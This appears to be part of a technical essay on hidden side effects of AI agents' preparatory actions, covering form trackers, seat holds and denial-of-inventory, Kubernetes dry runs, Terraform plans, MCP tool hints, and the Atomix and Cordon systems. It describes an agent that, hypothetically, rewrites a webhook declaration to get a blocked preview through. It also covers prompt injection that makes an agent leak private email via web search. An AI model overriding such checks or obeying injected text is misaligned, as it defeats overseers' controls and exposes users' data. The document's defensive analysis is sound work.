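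OpenAI takes no screenshots while the user controls ChatGPT's virtual browser, so a password the user types then doesn't appear in them. This doesn't protect against scripts on the page, because the password is still in the page's password field, where Yandex's scripts found passwords on 50 sites.

### Blocking trackers

Blocking trackers requires no action from the user and works even after approval. In an interview with PortSwigger, Acar recommended ad blockers such as uBlock Origin and browsers such as Brave and DuckDuckGo, which block requests to known trackers. Blocking cookies alone doesn't help. The researchers manually tested Safari and Firefox on ten sites, and neither browser's built-in protection stopped the collection.

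A tracker blocker can stop only the trackers it recognises. The researchers found 41 tracker domains that were missing from the popular blocklists. In the 2025 study, 84.60% of the scripts that intercepted and sent on typed text came from known trackers, so about 15% did not. A blocker also doesn't stop a site from saving an unsubmitted form on its own server, and blocking a script that the form depends on can break the form.

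The protection also has to be on in the browser the agent uses. Roh and colleagues cite earlier work that found agent software disabling or misconfiguring tracker blocking and other privacy features. A blocker installed on a user's laptop may not cover a virtual browser in a company's data centre.

Email aliases also help. Apple, Mozilla and DuckDuckGo offer addresses that forward messages to a person's real one. If the agent uses a new alias on every site, a tracker can't match the address with other records. An alias doesn't protect other information the agent enters, such as a phone number or a medical condition.

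### Approving the site before any typing

The user could also approve each site before the agent enters anything. For example, Google's help page says Gemini aims to ask before it opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing, according to Google. But approving a task is a weaker check than approving a site, because the user may not yet know which sites the agent will choose.

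A request that names only the site is also too broad, since Marta might trust an insurer with her travel dates but not her medical history. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, 2025) describes an add-on that pauses the agent when it finds highly sensitive information on a page and asks the user to allow or deny its use. A similar prompt for a form could ask Marta whether to give one named insurer her date of birth and travel dates.

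Wu and colleagues found in their permission study that people often answer such questions badly, and twenty insurers would mean twenty interruptions. The agent can reduce the interruptions by first comparing published prices and proposing two or three sites. A side panel is still better for a simple form because Marta can see the exact values before she decides. If a form shows its questions one page at a time, the agent should ask before it types on the first page, and again if a later page requests something she hasn't agreed to share. Tracker blocking should be on in both cases.

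## Seats and stock held while the agent prepares: bookings and checkouts

An agent that fills in the passenger form on an airline's site can take a seat off sale while the user decides whether to book. Typing into an insurance form may expose the user's data, but the insurer can still sell as many policies as before.

Sellers offer holds so that customers don't lose a seat while looking for their credit card. A person usually takes one hold and either buys or gives up the seat within minutes, but an agent can easily take several and then wait for approval from a user who is in a meeting.

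### Seats, stock and money

Airlines commonly hold a selected seat for 30 minutes to several hours, depending on the site, before they require payment. That range comes from *When Features Gets Exploited*, by Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues at Amadeus, a technology company that manages flight reservation sites. If nobody pays, the seat goes back on sale. The traveller must give a name and an email address to get the hold, so an agent that holds a seat for Marta tells the airline who she is, even if she later refuses the booking.

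Ticket sites typically hold seats for several minutes while a clock counts down on the checkout page. Shops vary more, with some letting a customer put the last pair of shoes in a basket without reserving it and others reserving it once checkout begins. A shop that reserves stock subtracts it from what it offers for sale. If it has ten belts, keeps one back in case of counting errors and holds two for customers at checkout, it offers seven. When the two holds lapse, it offers nine.

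A card authorisation holds money instead of stock. The seller asks the bank that issued the card to set an amount aside, and collects it later. The cardholder can't spend that money until the seller collects or releases it or the authorisation lapses, which often takes several days. On a debit card, this can leave someone short of cash even if the purchase never happens.

| Hold | How long it lasts | What ends it | Who bears the cost |
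|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid airline seat | 30 minutes to several hours | Payment, cancellation or expiry | The airline, and travellers who find the flight full |
| Stock or tickets in a timed checkout | Usually minutes, as the seller chooses | Purchase, release or expiry | The seller and other shoppers |
| Card authorisation | Often several days | The seller's charge or release, or expiry | The cardholder |

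Holding a seat or a pair of shoes is usually free for the user, so neither the user nor the agent has much reason to limit holds.

### How many seats go off sale

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, makes it possible to estimate the effect. The average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. For holds, this gives:

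average number held = shoppers per hour × holds per shopper × length of a hold in hours

Suppose sixty shoppers an hour ask their agents about the same flight, and each agent holds three seats for ten minutes, perhaps a window, an aisle and one with extra legroom, so that its user can choose. On average the agents keep 60 × 3 × 1/6 = 30 seats off sale. If each agent holds one seat, the average is 10. Each shopper wants only one seat, so when agents hold three, two out of three holds will lapse even if every shopper buys.

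| Length of each hold | Seats off sale, one hold per shopper | Seats off sale, three holds per shopper |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 | 15 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 30 |
| 30 minutes | 30 | 90 |
| 6 hours | 360 | 1,080 |

The shortest airline hold in the Amadeus account is thirty minutes. One specification for shopping agents gives checkout sessions a default lifetime of six hours, and a seller who held stock for that long would soon have none to offer. Many short-haul planes have fewer than 200 seats, so the figures in the last row could never occur on them. The flight would look full, and the airline would turn later shoppers away.

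These are averages for a steady flow of shoppers. When a popular concert goes on sale, most shoppers arrive at once, and the number of held seats can briefly be far higher.

Holding thirty seats does little harm on a flight with eighty empty ones, but if only 25 are left, the flight will often look sold out. Imagine that Tomas looks at 10:03, finds no seats and buys a ticket from another airline. At 10:10 several users reject the bookings their agents prepared, and the holds expire. The airline has its seats back but has lost the sale, and Tomas may have paid more or accepted a worse departure time. Releasing the seats reverses the holds but not their effect on Tomas and the airline, neither of whom ever saw an approval screen.

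### Denial of inventory

Sellers already know this pattern as an attack called denial of inventory, a term used by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which catalogues threats to web applications. *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory* defines it as using up stock without ever completing the purchase, unlike scalping, in which the attacker does acquire the goods. OWASP's examples include flight seats, hotel rooms and restaurant tables, along with things nobody buys, such as places in a queue. Although OWASP has attackers in mind, a well-meaning agent that holds a seat makes it just as unavailable to other customers.

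Airlines call the attack seat spinning. Chiapponi and colleagues describe a case from May 2022 in which attackers repeatedly reserved seats on one flight, sending a new request as soon as each hold expired. Most of their bookings were for six people, below the airline's maximum, possibly to avoid attention. When Amadeus capped bookings at four passengers, the attackers switched to groups of four. Amadeus then blocked requests that matched technical features of the attackers' browsers and devices, but the attackers changed these within 5.3 hours on average. They stopped two days before departure.

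The cap also affected honest customers, because larger families and groups had to split their bookings. Rules against holds often cause problems like this. According to Chiapponi and colleagues, attackers have since tended to start with small bookings, which look like everyone else's.

Some people hold seats to push customers to a competitor or to resell the seats at a higher price. Others hold cheap fares, hoping to force the price down before they buy. A few do it by hand, and some people advertise the trick on social media as a way to get a better seat.

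An honest agent could easily look like one of these attackers. If Marta hasn't answered when the hold runs out, a helpful agent may renew it, then renew it again half an hour later. Software that looks for unusually heavy traffic would miss both the agent and the attacker, since neither needs to send many requests. An airline that did detect the pattern might well block the agent too.

Airlines also prohibit speculative bookings by travel agencies and can bill an agency that makes them through an agency debit memo. This works because the agency has an account with the airline. A consumer whose AI agent uses the public website has no such account, so the airline can only use caps, shorter holds and blocking.

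### What the checkout specifications settle

Several companies have published specifications that let an agent buy through an API instead of through a shop's website. Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Google backs the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for checkout and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for proving that the user agreed to pay.

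In ACP and UCP, the agent opens a *checkout session*, a record on the seller's server of the items, prices, taxes and delivery options. The agent can update the session as the user makes choices, and then asks the seller to complete it. The session therefore exists before the user approves anything. Sellers mostly decide for themselves whether to hold stock for it.

OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* describes ACP checkout in ChatGPT. ChatGPT opens the session, the seller returns the full price, and ChatGPT completes the session with a payment method when the customer clicks "Buy". The seller may have the buyer's name, email address and delivery address before that click, although these are optional when the session opens.

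The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout* reference recommends cancelling a session "to release inventory" when the buyer leaves, and cancelling releases "any reserved inventory" according to the protocol's *Getting started for Sellers*. So a seller may reserve stock, but neither page requires it or limits how long the reservation lasts. The session has no expiry field either. If an agent crashes or its user never replies, the seller needs its own time limit to get the stock back.

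Under the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability*, a checkout session expires six hours after creation unless the seller sets another time. Normally the user must place the order on a screen run by ordinary, predictable software, not by the language model. The specification has an error code for out-of-stock items, but it doesn't settle whether opening a session should reserve stock.

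It is also inconsistent about when a session begins. In one passage, the agent's platform opens a session as soon as a user adds an item to a cart; in another, it does so when the user has shown an intention to buy, for example by clicking a button. The difference matters if the seller holds stock from the start of the session. An agent comparing six jackets for Marta might put all six in carts, but she would probably click "Buy" on only one. For its own checkout, Google opens a session at the later point, when the user clicks "Buy now" or "Checkout on Google", according to its *Native checkout REST API implementation*.

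Amazon's instructions for sellers who want to take orders through its assistant Alexa+ follow UCP but are more explicit about stock. They let the seller decide whether to hold inventory or pre-authorise funds when a session opens, and whether to support cancellation. Cancellation is optional because a session without such holds can be left to expire. A seller who holds stock should support cancellation, or a refusal after two minutes could leave the item off sale for the rest of the six hours.

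Card holds are less of a problem. Alexa+ sends the payment details only when the agent completes the purchase, so a seller could authorise a card earlier only if it already had one on file. The payment company Adyen also authorises the payment at completion in both its ACP and UCP integrations. In these flows, a user who refuses the purchase should normally have no money held on their card.

In the version of AP2 described in *Life of a Transaction*, the merchant signs the final cart, "signaling their commitment to fulfill it", before the user sees that signed cart and approves the payment. A merchant with one jacket left can either reserve it when signing, which creates a hold before the user approves the payment, or risk promising it to two customers and disappointing one of them.

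AP2's newer *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* keeps the merchant's signature and makes the merchant responsible for inventory integrity, but leaves the checkout details to the commerce protocol, which may be UCP. Neither specification therefore covers whether the merchant should reserve the jacket.

This gap is tolerable for clothes, because a shop can often order more, but it matters more for a hotel, which can't sell a room for a night that has passed. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is expanding into lodging and food, but its site describes the detailed specifications as "coming soon". It would be useful for them to include a rule on how long an agent may hold a room.

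Agent checkouts may still be uncommon. Eco, a payments company, reports that ChatGPT's Instant Checkout shopping feature closed in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had connected to it, while work on ACP continued. The figure of sixty agents an hour on one flight is therefore an illustration, not a measurement of current traffic.

### Searches that reserve nothing

Most of an agent's preparation holds no stock, but it still uses other people's computers. The travel trade calls the ratio of searches to bookings the look-to-book ratio. A seller pays to answer every search but earns money only from bookings.

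Agents can push up the ratio of searches to bookings because more searching takes their users no effort. Suppose Marta's agent checks four airlines for a trip to Lisbon, with five possible departure dates and five return dates. That is 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 searches, whereas Marta might have tried half a dozen combinations by hand. If one user in twenty books, the airlines together answer 2,000 searches for each booking.

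Stored results would reduce the load, but they go out of date. Sadanani writes in Stripe's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* that an agent needs to know whether a product is in stock now, "not 15 minutes ago". One platform asked whether the check was accurate to the millisecond. Each such check has to reach the seller's live system. Sadanani also expects that an agent might make thousands of small decisions a day, but doesn't say how many calls each sale involves.

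Sadanani mentions early examples of businesses charging agents for each call that returns stock levels, prices or delivery quotes, or that holds a pick-up slot. This isn't yet common in traditional retail. Charging is fairer to sellers, because whoever runs the agent pays for what it uses, but it means money is spent before the user approves anything. If each of Marta's searches cost one cent, she would have spent a dollar before the agent asked her anything, and she wouldn't get it back by refusing the flight. An agent that can pay for calls needs a spending limit before it starts.

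Free calls can also run out. Many services set a *rate limit*, the maximum number of calls an account may make in a given period. If Marta's company's account allows 1,000 flight searches a day, ten requests like hers would use them all, and her colleagues would have to wait until the next day to search. Her searches count toward the limit even if she decides not to travel.

Text messages cost more. When an agent tries to log in somewhere, the site may text its user a code and pay the phone network to deliver it. Chiapponi and colleagues describe fraudsters who make sites send huge numbers of these texts, sometimes for a share of the phone companies' fees. In 2023 Elon Musk claimed that such fraud was costing Twitter about $60 million a year, which no independent source has confirmed. An honest agent would add only a tiny fraction of that cost. But a site that exceeds the quota in its contract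 may be unable to send anyone a code, including people locked out of their accounts.

### Whether to hold, and when

An agent can quote a price without holding anything. It tells Marta that a room cost €140 at 10:05 and that the hotel had four left, then checks again when she approves. If the price has risen, it has to ask her a second time. This leaves the rooms available to other travellers, and it works well when there is plenty of stock.

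The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) allows a checkout link that contains the details of the purchase, so the seller can rebuild the checkout from the link without having stored it. The agent could show Marta links to three shops, and none of them would have a session open in her name until she clicked. The item might still sell out before then.

When stock is short, holding one option is easier to justify than holding three. In the flight example, this cuts the number of seats off sale from 30 to 10, and the agent can still quote the alternatives. The agent's developer can enforce a one-hold limit better than the airline can, because an airline sees only requests. The airline's cap on group size after the 2022 attack restricted families as well as attackers.

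Sellers can also shorten the hold. Cutting it from ten minutes to five halves the number of seats off sale, provided that agents don't renew. The session can last longer than the hold. The seller could keep Marta's cart for six hours but release the jacket after ten minutes, and tell her at completion if somebody else has bought it. She would at least not have to enter everything again. But short holds favour people who answer quickly, and a user who answers two hours later has no more protection than one with a plain quote.

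Asking before placing a hold shortens the time it lasts. The agent sends Marta its quotes and asks whether it should hold one of the rooms. When she replies, she is at her screen and can check the details and pay straight away. If that takes two minutes, the sixty shoppers in the example keep 60 × 1 × 2/60 = 2 seats off sale on average, even though each of them gets a hold. The drawbacks are that Marta has to answer an extra question and that someone else sometimes takes the room before she does.

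In AP2's autonomous mode, the user approves a set of limits in advance, and the agent may buy anything that fits them. Marta could allow any hotel near the client's office for up to €150 a night. The agent then books as soon as it finds a match, so no room is held while the agent waits for her. AP2 recommends that the permission expire as soon as the task allows, and the agent can't present it for another purchase until a seller has rejected the previous one. But Marta doesn't get to review the actual room before the agent books it, which was the reason for staging the purchase. The mode suits a plain train ticket better than a hotel she has never seen.

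When a flight has only a few seats left, the agent should ask the user before holding one. For anything plentiful, it should quote a price without holding the item. If the user refuses after the agent has placed a hold, the agent should cancel it at once. If the user refuses two minutes into a ten-minute hold, letting the hold expire keeps the seat off sale five times as long as necessary.

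## Previews that change things: dry runs in Kubernetes

Many tools for changing computer systems offer a *dry run*, which shows what an action would do without carrying it out. An agent can use one to show a person the likely result of a change before asking for approval. But an accurate preview often depends on other programs, which may change something in the process.

Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. An engineer sends the central Kubernetes server a description of what should be running, such as three copies of an online shop, and Kubernetes starts or replaces copies until the cluster matches the description.

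### Why the preview runs on the server

Engineers control Kubernetes with a command-line tool called kubectl. Its original dry-run feature ran entirely on the engineer's own computer, so it had no side effects, but its preview could be wrong. *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that some checks happen only on the server. The server also fills in missing settings, and other programs can alter a request before the server saves it. An engineer could therefore approve a local preview and get a different result.

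Kubernetes' design proposal *KEP-576* (2018) improved the dry run by moving it to the server. The engineer adds a dry-run flag to a request to create, change or delete something. The server fills in the defaults, merges the change with what already exists, runs its usual checks and returns the finished description. It skips only the last step, saving the result. If a real request would fail because the name is already taken, the dry run fails too. The preview leaves out a few values that would differ anyway, such as the random identifier the server gives each new object. The kubectl diff command shows only the differences between the preview and the current state, which is what a person approving the change most needs to see.

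Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real change, so an agent that can preview a change can also make that change by leaving out the dry-run flag. Similarly, a program that can save a Gmail draft can also send it. To make approval binding, a team has to give the Kubernetes permissions to a separate program, which adds the flag to everything the agent sends until a person approves.

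### Checks that also change things

One of the server's built-in checks enforces quotas by subtracting each request from what a team has left. Suppose a team may use 20 processors, already uses 12, and previews a program that needs 6. If the check also subtracted previews, it would show 2 processors free instead of 8. A second preview of the same program would fail, and so would a colleague's real request for 4, although the previewed program had never started. KEP-576 called for Kubernetes' developers to review every built-in check and correct any that treated previews as real.

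They couldn't do the same for checks that other people write. A company can connect its own programs, called admission webhooks, which the server contacts whenever a matching request arrives. A webhook might reject a program that has no named owner, or add a required setting. It can run outside the cluster, and its code may belong to another company.

Most webhooks only check the request, but some also change things elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, a company's webhook reserves a network address in a separate database for each new program. An agent does a dry run of twelve versions of a configuration, and the engineer then rejects the change. The database still lists twelve addresses as taken, even though Kubernetes has saved nothing.

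A real request can cause the same problem, because the webhook does its work before the server saves anything. A later webhook may still reject the request, or the server may lose power. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* therefore requires any webhook with side effects to have a process that periodically compares its records with the cluster and corrects the records. This process resembles Gray's compensating transactions, except that it runs on a schedule. The twelve addresses remain unavailable until the next run.

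### Declaring side effects in advance

KEP-576 proposed that each webhook's registration state, yes or no, whether the webhook could handle dry runs. Kubernetes instead adopted a field called sideEffects with two main values. "None" means that calling the webhook never has side effects. "NoneOnDryRun" means that the webhook may have side effects but suppresses them when a request carries the dry-run flag, which the server passes along to it.

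If a dry run would reach a webhook with neither declaration, the server doesn't contact that webhook and rejects the whole request. For the invented address webhook, the possible outcomes are:

| Declaration | What the webhook does in a dry run | What the engineer gets | Addresses taken after 12 dry runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nothing, because the server doesn't contact it | An error | 0 |
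| NoneOnDryRun, and correct | Checks the request and reserves nothing | A preview | 0 |
| None or NoneOnDryRun, but wrong | Checks the request and reserves an address | A preview | Up to 12 |

To an engineer reading the preview, the second and third rows look exactly alike.

### The Elastic operator's missing line

In the undated thread *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working* on Elastic's forum, a user reported a case that belongs in the first row. ECK is Elastic's operator, a program that installs and manages its search software, Elasticsearch, on Kubernetes. The user's dry run returned an error that one of Elastic's webhooks "does not support dry run". In the registration, nine entries in a row read "Side Effects: Unknown".

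The problem arose because the user had installed ECK from a single ready-made file. That file also had to work on older versions of Kubernetes that didn't recognise the field, so Elastic had left the field out. Elastic also offered installation through Helm, a packaging tool for Kubernetes, which filled in the correct value if the cluster's version supported it. Someone replied, advising the user to edit the registration by hand or with a tool.

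The server had refused a preview because a line of text was missing. A user who hadn't written the webhook could restore the preview by adding that line, without changing the webhook's code. The user had good reason to add it, since Elastic's other installation method set the value automatically. But the procedure would also have let a user add the line on a guess.

Webhook authors can prevent this problem for their users. Knative, a project that adds features to Kubernetes, tells users in *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* that its webhooks take part in dry runs, so the preview includes their checks and defaults.

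### What the declaration is worth

Kubernetes relies on a webhook's author to declare its side effects correctly, and its documentation describes no test of whether a webhook marked "None" really has none. Systems that delay an agent's actions until approval also depend on correct labels. According to Kubernetes, the dry run had gone through four releases without a serious bug before it left beta testing. That is reassuring about the server but weaker evidence about webhooks, because a wrong declaration would show up only as strange entries in somebody else's database.

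An administrator can enforce "None" but not "NoneOnDryRun". A webhook marked "None" should never need to write anywhere, so the administrator can remove its passwords for other systems and block its outgoing connections. If it then stops working, the declaration was probably wrong. A webhook marked "NoneOnDryRun" can't be restricted this way because it needs to write when a request is real. The best available check for it is to send a few dry runs in a test cluster and look for changes in the systems the webhook can reach.

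Refusing by default is the right choice for the address webhook because it prevents effects that nobody agreed to. But one undeclared webhook can block previews of every object it covers, even if the webhook is harmless, as Elastic's probably was. An engineer who can't get a preview may go back to the local dry run, which misses the server's checks, or apply the change without a preview. Applying the change calls the same webhook without the dry-run flag and saves the result.

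An agent with permission to edit webhook registrations might take a third route, writing "None" where the field is empty and trying again. Another webhook can't prevent this. According to a comment in the Kubernetes code that the database company Materialize publishes, the server never calls webhooks on changes to webhook registrations, because a faulty webhook could otherwise block its own removal. The protection has to come from ordinary permissions, and an agent that prepares changes for approval doesn't need permission to edit webhook registrations.

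The same comment adds that only webhooks registered through an older interface may carry the value "Some" or "Unknown". Authors who use the current interface must declare one of the two acceptable values. This pushes them to make their webhooks respect the flag, but an author in a hurry can also choose "None" just to get the webhook installed. The plan in KEP-576 was to eventually drop the field and have the server assume that every webhook supported dry runs. Kubernetes still requires the declaration, which at least makes authors consider whether their webhooks support dry runs.

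A preview can disclose information even when a webhook truthfully declares "None" for side effects, because Kubernetes counts only changes as side effects. For each request, the server sends the webhook the proposed object and the requester's username and groups. If an outside company runs the webhook, an engineer who previews a shop for an unannounced product reveals the product to that company. Some webhooks cover every type of object, including those that store passwords.

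### Terraform runs code to make a plan

HashiCorp's Terraform creates servers, databases and other cloud resources from a written configuration. "terraform plan" lists the changes Terraform would make, and "terraform apply" makes them. Many teams run the plan automatically when somebody opens a pull request, so reviewers can read it before merging.

To produce a plan, Terraform may have to read *data sources*, which fetch values such as the name of the latest system image. According to HashiCorp's documentation, Terraform reads them before making the plan if the query's inputs are already known, so that the plan can show actual values. If the query depends on something that doesn't exist yet, Terraform runs it during the apply step. The earlier reads can't be deferred without leaving gaps in the plan the reviewer sees.

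Two data sources that HashiCorp maintains do more than look things up. According to trackr.live's *Plan Before Review* (2026), "external" runs a program on the machine during the plan, with the same privileges as Terraform itself. The other, "http", sends a web request. HashiCorp's *External Data Source* describes "external" as an "escape hatch" for exceptional situations. Terraform also starts its provider plugins, the programs that connect to each cloud service, as part of the run.

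Suppose an agent opens a pull request that contains an "external" data source, perhaps because it copied an example from a web page. Generating the plan runs the program that the data source specifies. By the time a reviewer reads the plan and closes the request, the program has already run on a machine that may hold the company's cloud passwords. GitHub's "Approve and run workflows" button addresses this problem for builds, and a team can use the same approval here if it reads the configuration before clicking.

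HashiCorp's protection depends on trusting the people involved. Its bulletin about a flaw in another Terraform command, *Terraform Allows Arbitrary File Write During Init Operation* (2023), repeats the company's advice to use trusted providers and modules (reusable pieces of configuration) and to control who can change the configuration. That advice is sensible for a small team of colleagues, but it is much weaker protection when an agent writes the configuration after reading material from strangers.

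A team can search for "external" and "http" data sources before running a plan, which catches the most direct cases but not code hidden in a provider. Running the plan with read-only credentials, on a machine that can reach only the cloud services the plan needs, limits the damage from both, though some information could still leave through those services.

### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

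Agents use many tools that have no dry run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting them. A server offers tools, such as "search email" or "delete file", and a client, the application that runs the agent, calls them. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* gives their meanings and the values a client should assume when a hint is missing:

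| Hint | What "true" means | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things as well as add them | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no additional effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

These defaults assume the worst, as Kubernetes does with undeclared webhooks, but the consequences are milder. A cautious client that finds no hints can ask the user to confirm and then call the tool, whereas Kubernetes refuses the dry run.

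The hints are also less specific than Kubernetes' flag, which is sent with each request and lets the webhook behave differently during a dry run. A server usually describes a tool once, in its definition, so the description has to fit every call. A tool that runs any database command can read a customer list or delete it, so its author can't truthfully mark it read-only, and a client that follows the hints will interrupt the user even for harmless lookups.

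During the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The developers compromised by calling every flag a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it, according to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The post acknowledges that a dishonest server can mark a tool read-only and delete files anyway. It recommends network controls or an isolated environment for anyone who needs a guarantee.

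The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), published on 28 July, still requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the hints. A client may therefore use them to skip confirmations for a company's own internal server but shouldn't do so for one that a user found on the internet. But the March post reports that most clients trust all installed servers equally. Someone who installs an unknown server to check the weather may have accepted its labels for every other tool it offers.

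Correct labels can mislead as well. Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, and they often run read-only tools without asking. But a web search is both read-only and open-world. Nadia's search for a fertility clinic changed nothing on the search company's servers except perhaps a log, so "read-only" would have been a fair label, just as GET is a "safe" method in HTTP. A client that skipped confirmation because of that label would have sent her query without showing it to her. According to the reference page for the hints, read-only tools have no side effects beyond the computing resources they use, which is true only if disclosing information doesn't count as a side effect.

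A better rule would skip the question only for tools that are both read-only and closed-world. The question would then have come up before Nadia's search. The rule would still skip it for a tool that searches one company's fixed set of records on that company's server, even though the company receives whatever the agent types.

Tools also become riskier in combination. Even if an email search and a web search are both labeled accurately, a prompt injection can make the agent read a private message with the first and put it into a query with the second. The March post suggests that software could block open-world tools once the agent has accessed private data in a session. The existing hints don't mark which tools read private data, so the client would have to get that information elsewhere. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, one of five related proposals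 open in March.

The specification also recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. Because this is only a recommendation, a client that sends Nadia's query without showing it first still complies.

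## Delaying effects until approval: the Atomix and Cordon experiments

An MCP client that asks for approval of each tool call may interrupt the user many times in one task. Atomix and Cordon, two research systems from 2026, let the agent finish the task before settling all its effects together. If the task fails or someone rejects it, the systems discard the effects they held back and try to undo those that have already happened. Both follow Gray's rule of deferring effects that cannot be undone.

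Emails and file changes suit this treatment well. Web searches don't, and the reason would limit any other software that works the same way.

### How Atomix handles a holiday booking

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate Atomix with an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. A developer writes an adapter of about 17 lines of code for each tool. The adapter names the resources the tool touches, assigns its effect to a class and, where possible, supplies a way to cancel the effect. The class determines when the tool runs.

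| Class in Atomix | Example | When the agent calls the tool | If the task commits | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Refundable flight reservation | Runs at once and returns the real reply | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Reversible with cost | Hotel reservation with a cancellation fee | Runs at once and returns the real reply | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it, but the fee remains |
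| Bufferable | Change to a local file | Waits, and the agent gets a placeholder reply | Atomix makes the change | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Confirmation email | Waits, and the agent gets a reply that the email is queued | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

Atomix's label "reversible" covers anything a second action can cancel, so it includes effects that are only compensable, like the hotel booking.

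In the example, the hotel and the car company return real confirmations as soon as the agent reserves. If the flight reservation then fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and deletes the waiting email, so the recipient never hears about the trip. The hotel may still charge its fee, which Atomix reports to the system's operator as unresolved.

The hotel and the car company have seen the reservations by then, and cancelling doesn't take back the guest's name and dates. Anyone else who checked their availability could have seen the reservations too. Mohammadi and colleagues call this visibility "the price of supporting unmodified providers".

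Atomix has no built-in approval screen. It commits once the agent has finished its work on the task and earlier work on the same resources is done. Developers can add a check just before the commit, which would be the natural place for a person's decision. Atomix itself doesn't check whether an action is sensible. In a test with 22 invalid actions, it committed all 22 without the added check and none with it.

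Putting a person there would delay later tasks that touch the same booking, because they have to wait until the earlier one finishes. If Marta is in a meeting, a colleague's agent trying to change her hotel dates waits too. Atomix also retries a task if another task under its control has changed something the agent read. It doesn't detect a price change made by the hotel itself, so the agent would need to check the price again once Marta approves.

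Approval also doesn't guarantee that every effect succeeds. If a task has two irreversible effects, such as a payment and an email, Atomix releases them one after the other. The first may succeed and the second fail permanently, and no software built on ordinary web services and mail servers can prevent that. Making the payment first would be wise, so that the client never gets an email about a booking that fell through.

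### Recovery from faults and unwanted emails

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery by making tool calls fail at random while an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 worked on customer service tasks for a shop, from the τ-bench benchmark. In one kind of fault, the tool did its work but the reply was lost, so the agent couldn't tell whether to try again. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it and left no duplicate or half-cancelled actions behind.

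When each call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%). Six alternatives finished between 0% and 7%. A seventh, which saves the state of the work and replays the steps after a fault, finished 16 of 30 (53%), a statistical tie with Atomix. The two designs also tied in a larger run of 114 trials with a 10% fault rate.

The researchers acknowledge that faults this frequent are a stress test. The samples are also small enough for chance to matter a good deal. Atomix scored 73% with a 10% fault rate but only 60% with no faults, on ten tasks. The researchers built their own versions of older methods for the comparison, and commercial products might do better.

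The second test is closer to staging. The researchers set up tasks that would end in an abort for one of five reasons, with 100 attempts for each, and counted how many emails went out anyway.

| Design | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Two older methods, with extra code written for the email tool | 0 |
| Save and replay | 200 |
| Cancel afterwards | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
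| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

With 500 attempts and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.74%. Every design delivered all 500 emails it should have sent, so Atomix didn't succeed by blocking everything.

One of the five reasons was a veto just before the commit, which is the closest of the five to a person clicking No. In those trials, every design with any protection held the email back, including the wrongly labelled version of Atomix. The differences between designs came from the other four reasons, which were failed tools, timeouts, outdated information and competing plans. For a plain refusal, a much simpler system might work as well, as long as it holds the email until the person has answered.

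The zero result also depends on the developer classifying the email correctly. Atomix doesn't check the label, much as Kubernetes doesn't check a webhook's declaration. Atomix also doesn't control tool calls that bypass an adapter.

Atomix keeps an accurate list of the effects it couldn't undo. When the researchers made some cancellations fail on purpose, Atomix identified every task that had left something behind. With that feature off, it wrongly reported 36 of 600 tasks as clean. Such a list would help someone who refuses a trip by showing an uncancelled car or a hotel fee, though it wouldn't show what the hotel had learned about them.

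### Cordon's copy, outbox and record of sources

Cordon focuses more on where information came from. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating a computer outage. It reads logs that happen to contain an API key (a password for a program), summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the fault and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step looks reasonable, but the key, or something derived from it, could end up in the message.

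Cordon keeps the agent's local edits and deletions in *shadow state*, a separate view of the files. The agent sees these changes when it reads a file again, but the real files don't change until the commit. If the task aborts, Cordon discards the shadow state.

The Slack message goes into an *outbox*, which records its destination, its content and any approval it still needs. Cordon sends the message only after the commit.

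Cordon also records what each result was derived from, which Chen and colleagues call lineage. When the agent summarises the logs and uses the summary in a message, Cordon links the summary to the logs and the message to the summary. It can therefore trace the message to a file containing a secret, such as a key, even if the agent has encoded the key or described it in other words. A filter that searches outgoing text for passwords would miss the key in either form.

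Before committing, Cordon checks the links, file changes and waiting messages together against the user's request and the company's rules. If a message needs a person's consent, the approval covers only that message and destination, for a limited time. This is better than asking whether an agent may "use Slack", because the person sees the actual message and Cordon tracks which files it is based on.

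### The test on 45 risky tasks

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 tasks that would lead an agent to do something harmful over several steps, such as sending secrets out, deleting large numbers of files or changing sensitive settings through an innocent-looking command. The harm happened in every task without protection, and Cordon stopped it every time before the commit. Defences adapted from existing approaches, such as prompt filters, tool permissions and sandboxes, stopped the harm in 14 tasks, missed it in 26 and noticed it in five only after it was done.

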